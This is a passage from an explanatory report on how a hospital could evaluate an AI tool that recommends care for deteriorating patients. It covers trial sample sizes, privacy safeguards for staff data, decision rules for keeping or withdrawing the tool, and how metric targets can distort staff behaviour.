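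The intraclass correlation is partly a guess. *The efficacy of an integrated empowerment and narrative nursing program*, a trial with neonatal nurses, observed values of 0.015 to 0.021 for burnout, while *HELLO*, a trial in intensive care, assumed 0.15. The hospital would need about 397 staff per group if the correlation is 0.02 and about 1,344 if it is 0.15. It should estimate the correlation from its own past staff surveys if it can.

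Repeated surveys reduce the number of wards needed because each ward serves partly as its own comparison. A badly staffed ward may have high burnout in every survey. In a single survey, that could look like an effect of the tool, but with repeated surveys the analysts can see that burnout was high before the launch. If the same people answer each time, lasting differences between individuals also cancel out.

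*Sample size and power calculations for open cohort longitudinal cluster randomized trials* (Kasza, Hooper and colleagues, 2020) provides a formula that accounts for both effects. The table applies it to this hospital and shows the number of wards needed, rounded up to make equal groups. It assumes that the correlation from one survey to the next is 0.8 for differences between wards and 0.6 for differences between colleagues.

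| Replies per ward | One survey, parallel trial | Five surveys, different staff each time | Five surveys, same staff each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| 15 | 58 | 24 | 12 |
| 8 | 86 | 36 | 20 |

The hospital's 24 wards are therefore just enough if half the staff reply, even if different people reply each time. These figures assume that the effect doesn't change with length of use, and estimating a separate effect for each length takes more wards. A parallel trial also gains from repeated surveys. With one survey before launch and one at the end, it would need 20 wards if all 30 people on each ward answered both times.

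Getting half the staff to reply will be difficult. In *Physician and Nurse Well-Being and Preferred Interventions to Address Burnout*, a survey at 60 US hospitals, 26% of doctors and nurses responded, which here would mean about eight people per ward. At a Texas hospital described in *Emotional and Organizational Factors in Nurse Well‐Being*, only about 12% of nurses did. Maunder and colleagues gave participants a gift card worth about US$15 for each questionnaire and kept 76% of them until the fourth survey, but those participants had volunteered from a workforce of about 6,000. A larger sample also doesn't help if exhausted people are the ones who don't reply, so paid time to answer may help more than another reminder.

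### Keeping staff data from becoming surveillance

Records collected to evaluate the tool can also be used to monitor the people who use it. A manager who starts with a ward's average response time to recommendations can filter the log by shift and soon see how quickly each nurse responds. If the hospital links the survey to the log, someone could also find out which nurse is burned out.

Managers may have good reasons for wanting some of this information. In the Saudi trial, all nursing and physician managers could see a dashboard for each ward, showing the number of alerts, the share staff had followed up, and how long that took. This could help a manager notice that a ward was missing alerts. The same information about individuals would be much easier to misuse, because a nurse who takes nine minutes to answer an alert may be careless or may be resuscitating another patient.

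Greengrass proposes limits on what anyone may infer about a clinician from records of their work with AI, who may see those records, and for what purpose. The hospital adopts similar limits before it collects any data. Digital Health Canada's minimum evaluation rules out new uses of data. Linking survey answers to audit logs would be a new use, so the hospital keeps them separate and compares only group averages.

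The first safeguard is to pool survey results. Managers see them only for groups of six wards, about 180 staff each, and never for fewer than ten respondents. A minimum group size isn't enough, because someone could work out one person's score from two published averages. If 11 nurses have an average burnout score of 1.5 and the ten who work days have an average of 1.4, the remaining nurse must have scored 2.5. The hospital therefore fixes the groups in advance and doesn't produce extra breakdowns on request.

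The survey doesn't need names either. Kasza and colleagues' method uses the average for each ward at each survey, so the hospital still benefits from asking the same people repeatedly even if it can't link their answers. Without those links, though, it can't check whether the people who stopped replying were more exhausted than the rest. If the hospital needs that check, an outside organisation could hold the codes that link each person's answers and destroy them on an agreed date.

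The second safeguard is to keep the evaluation separate from staff appraisal. Line managers and the personnel department can't see individual survey answers, AI-off scores or drill results, and a written rule bars the hospital from using them to decide discipline, pay or rosters. If a patient comes to harm, the hospital investigates through its normal safety process, using the patient's record. Staff should know before they take part that the hospital can't promise complete secrecy, because a court might order it to hand over evaluation data.

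Staff representatives make these promises more credible. Elected nurses and doctors hold half the seats on the committee that runs the evaluation, approve any new use of the data and see the results at the same time as managers. They also help set the decision rules before launch. If managers could quietly change the rules afterwards, staff would have good reason not to answer honestly.

### Deciding what to do with the results

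Suppose the analysts adjust for changes over time and get the following invented results. The hospital tries two decision rules on them. One adds the gains and losses into a weighted score, and the other sets a minimum level for each outcome.

| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Minimum level | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients treated within 30 minutes | 70% | 79% | No fall | +1.50 |
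| Burnout (0 to 4) | 1.20 | 1.10 | Rise of less than 0.2 | +0.05 |
| Deterioration recognised in AI-off sessions | 74% | 72% | Fall of less than 5 points | −0.04 |
| Wrong recommendations stopped in drills | 80% | 55% | At least 70% | −0.50 |
| Autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.6 | 3.5 | Fall of less than 0.2 | −0.05 |

The weighted points for each outcome are

points = weight × change ÷ smallest change that matters

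with improvements counted as positive. Timely treatment has a weight of 50%, drills have 20% and the other three outcomes have 10% each. The hospital set the smallest change that matters at 3 percentage points for treatment, so a 9-point improvement earns 0.5 × 9 ÷ 3, or 1.5 points. For drills it chose 10 percentage points, so a 25-point fall loses 0.5. (It used 0.2 for burnout and autonomy, and 5 percentage points for the AI-off sessions.)

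The total is +0.96, so the weighted score favours keeping the tool. The tool fails under the other rule, because nurses stopped only 55% of the wrong recommendations and the minimum was 70%. The failure is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 55% represents 33 of 60 nurses, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 68%.

Supporters of the weighted score can argue that patients did better overall, even after any harm from errors that nurses failed to stop. If the treatment figure already includes that harm, a separate penalty for poor drill results partly counts it twice. A strict minimum could deny 9 in every 100 deteriorating patients timely treatment because of a simulation result. It also treats results of 69% and 71% as completely different.

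But the trial covers only the errors the tool made in those 40 weeks, while the hospital based its minimum on what might happen later. It expected 40 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 and would accept staff acting on no more than 12 of them, so staff had to reject at least 28 of the 40, or 70%. If they rejected only 55%, they would act on 18. If a faulty update raised the number of wrong recommendations to 200 in every 1,000, staff rejecting 55% would act on 90 of them, compared with 40 at the original 80%.

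The weighted score also depends heavily on the weights. Moving weight from treatment to drills would turn the total negative once drills counted for more than about 37%. No formula exists for choosing between 20% and 37%, so two reasonable committees could reach opposite decisions from the same results.

Minimum levels are better for protections that the hospital's safety case depends on, because a gain on another measure doesn't make up for losing them. For example, faster treatment for one patient doesn't protect another from a wrong recommendation. A weighted score is more useful for choosing between versions of the tool that all meet the minimums, such as versions with different alert thresholds. The list of minimums should be short, because each extra one makes it more likely that an acceptable tool will fail by chance.

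The hospital also has to decide how to treat uncertain results. Requiring the whole confidence interval to lie within the limit is safer than requiring "no significant rise in burnout", which a survey with very few replies would nearly always pass. If the interval for the change in burnout runs from a fall of 0.23 to a rise of 0.03, the hospital can be reasonably confident that any rise is below the limit of 0.2. If it ran from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 0.3, the hospital would need more data, even though the average improvement would be the same.

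If the tool fails a minimum, the hospital may be able to fix the problem before deciding whether to remove it. Suppose 54 of the 60 nurses noticed the planted error before launch and 48 stopped it, but after eight weeks of use only 39 noticed it and 33 stopped it. Most of those who noticed could still stop it, so the main problem is that nurses are checking less carefully. The hospital could have nurses record their own view of the patient before they see the recommendation, then repeat the drill eight weeks later with 60 different nurses.

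Until then, the hospital keeps the tool on because patients now get faster treatment, but a nurse from the rapid response team checks the recommendations that could do the most harm. The hospital doesn't extend the tool to more wards. If the second drill also falls short, it must either withdraw the tool or pay for the extra check permanently. It can no longer tell regulators or patients that ward nurses will catch the tool's errors.

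### How targets distort the measures

A measure can stop being useful once people have a reason to improve the number itself, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose managers worry about automation bias and tell every ward to override 10% of recommendations. A ward that has been overriding 40 in every 1,000 now needs 60 more. The easiest way is to decline a sound recommendation and enter the same order by hand a few minutes later. The logged override rate rises, but staff are not exercising any more independent judgement, and 60 patients have waited longer for treatment.

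Reviewers can detect these overrides for show by checking whether the declined treatment was ordered for the patient soon afterwards. A target for a low override rate would instead lead staff to accept recommendations and then cancel them. The hospital therefore sets no target for the override rate and uses it only to decide which wards' recommendations to review.

Speed targets carry a similar risk. A dashboard like the one in the Saudi trial shows managers how soon staff documented their response to an alert. If a ward's reputation depends on that figure, staff may record a response first and see the patient later. The hospital could instead measure the time until someone examines the patient or starts treatment, which is harder to fake.

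A ward's average burnout score can improve without anyone feeling better if its most exhausted staff don't answer the survey. Suppose a ward of 30 has an average score of 1.5, and its five most exhausted people average 3. If a manager with a burnout target discourages those five from answering, the average of the other 25 is 1.2. This apparent improvement of 0.3 is larger than the effect the trial was designed to detect. Managers' bonuses should therefore not depend on the score, and the hospital should publish the response rate beside it.

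The hospital also has to protect the 70% minimum for drills, because ward managers might try to meet it by sending their best nurses or rehearsing the likely error with them. The evaluation team selects the nurses at random, writes a new error for each round and doesn't tell managers what it will be. If scores rise sharply after a round of training, the team adds a different kind of error to see whether nurses have become better at checking recommendations or have only learned to recognise the kind they practised.
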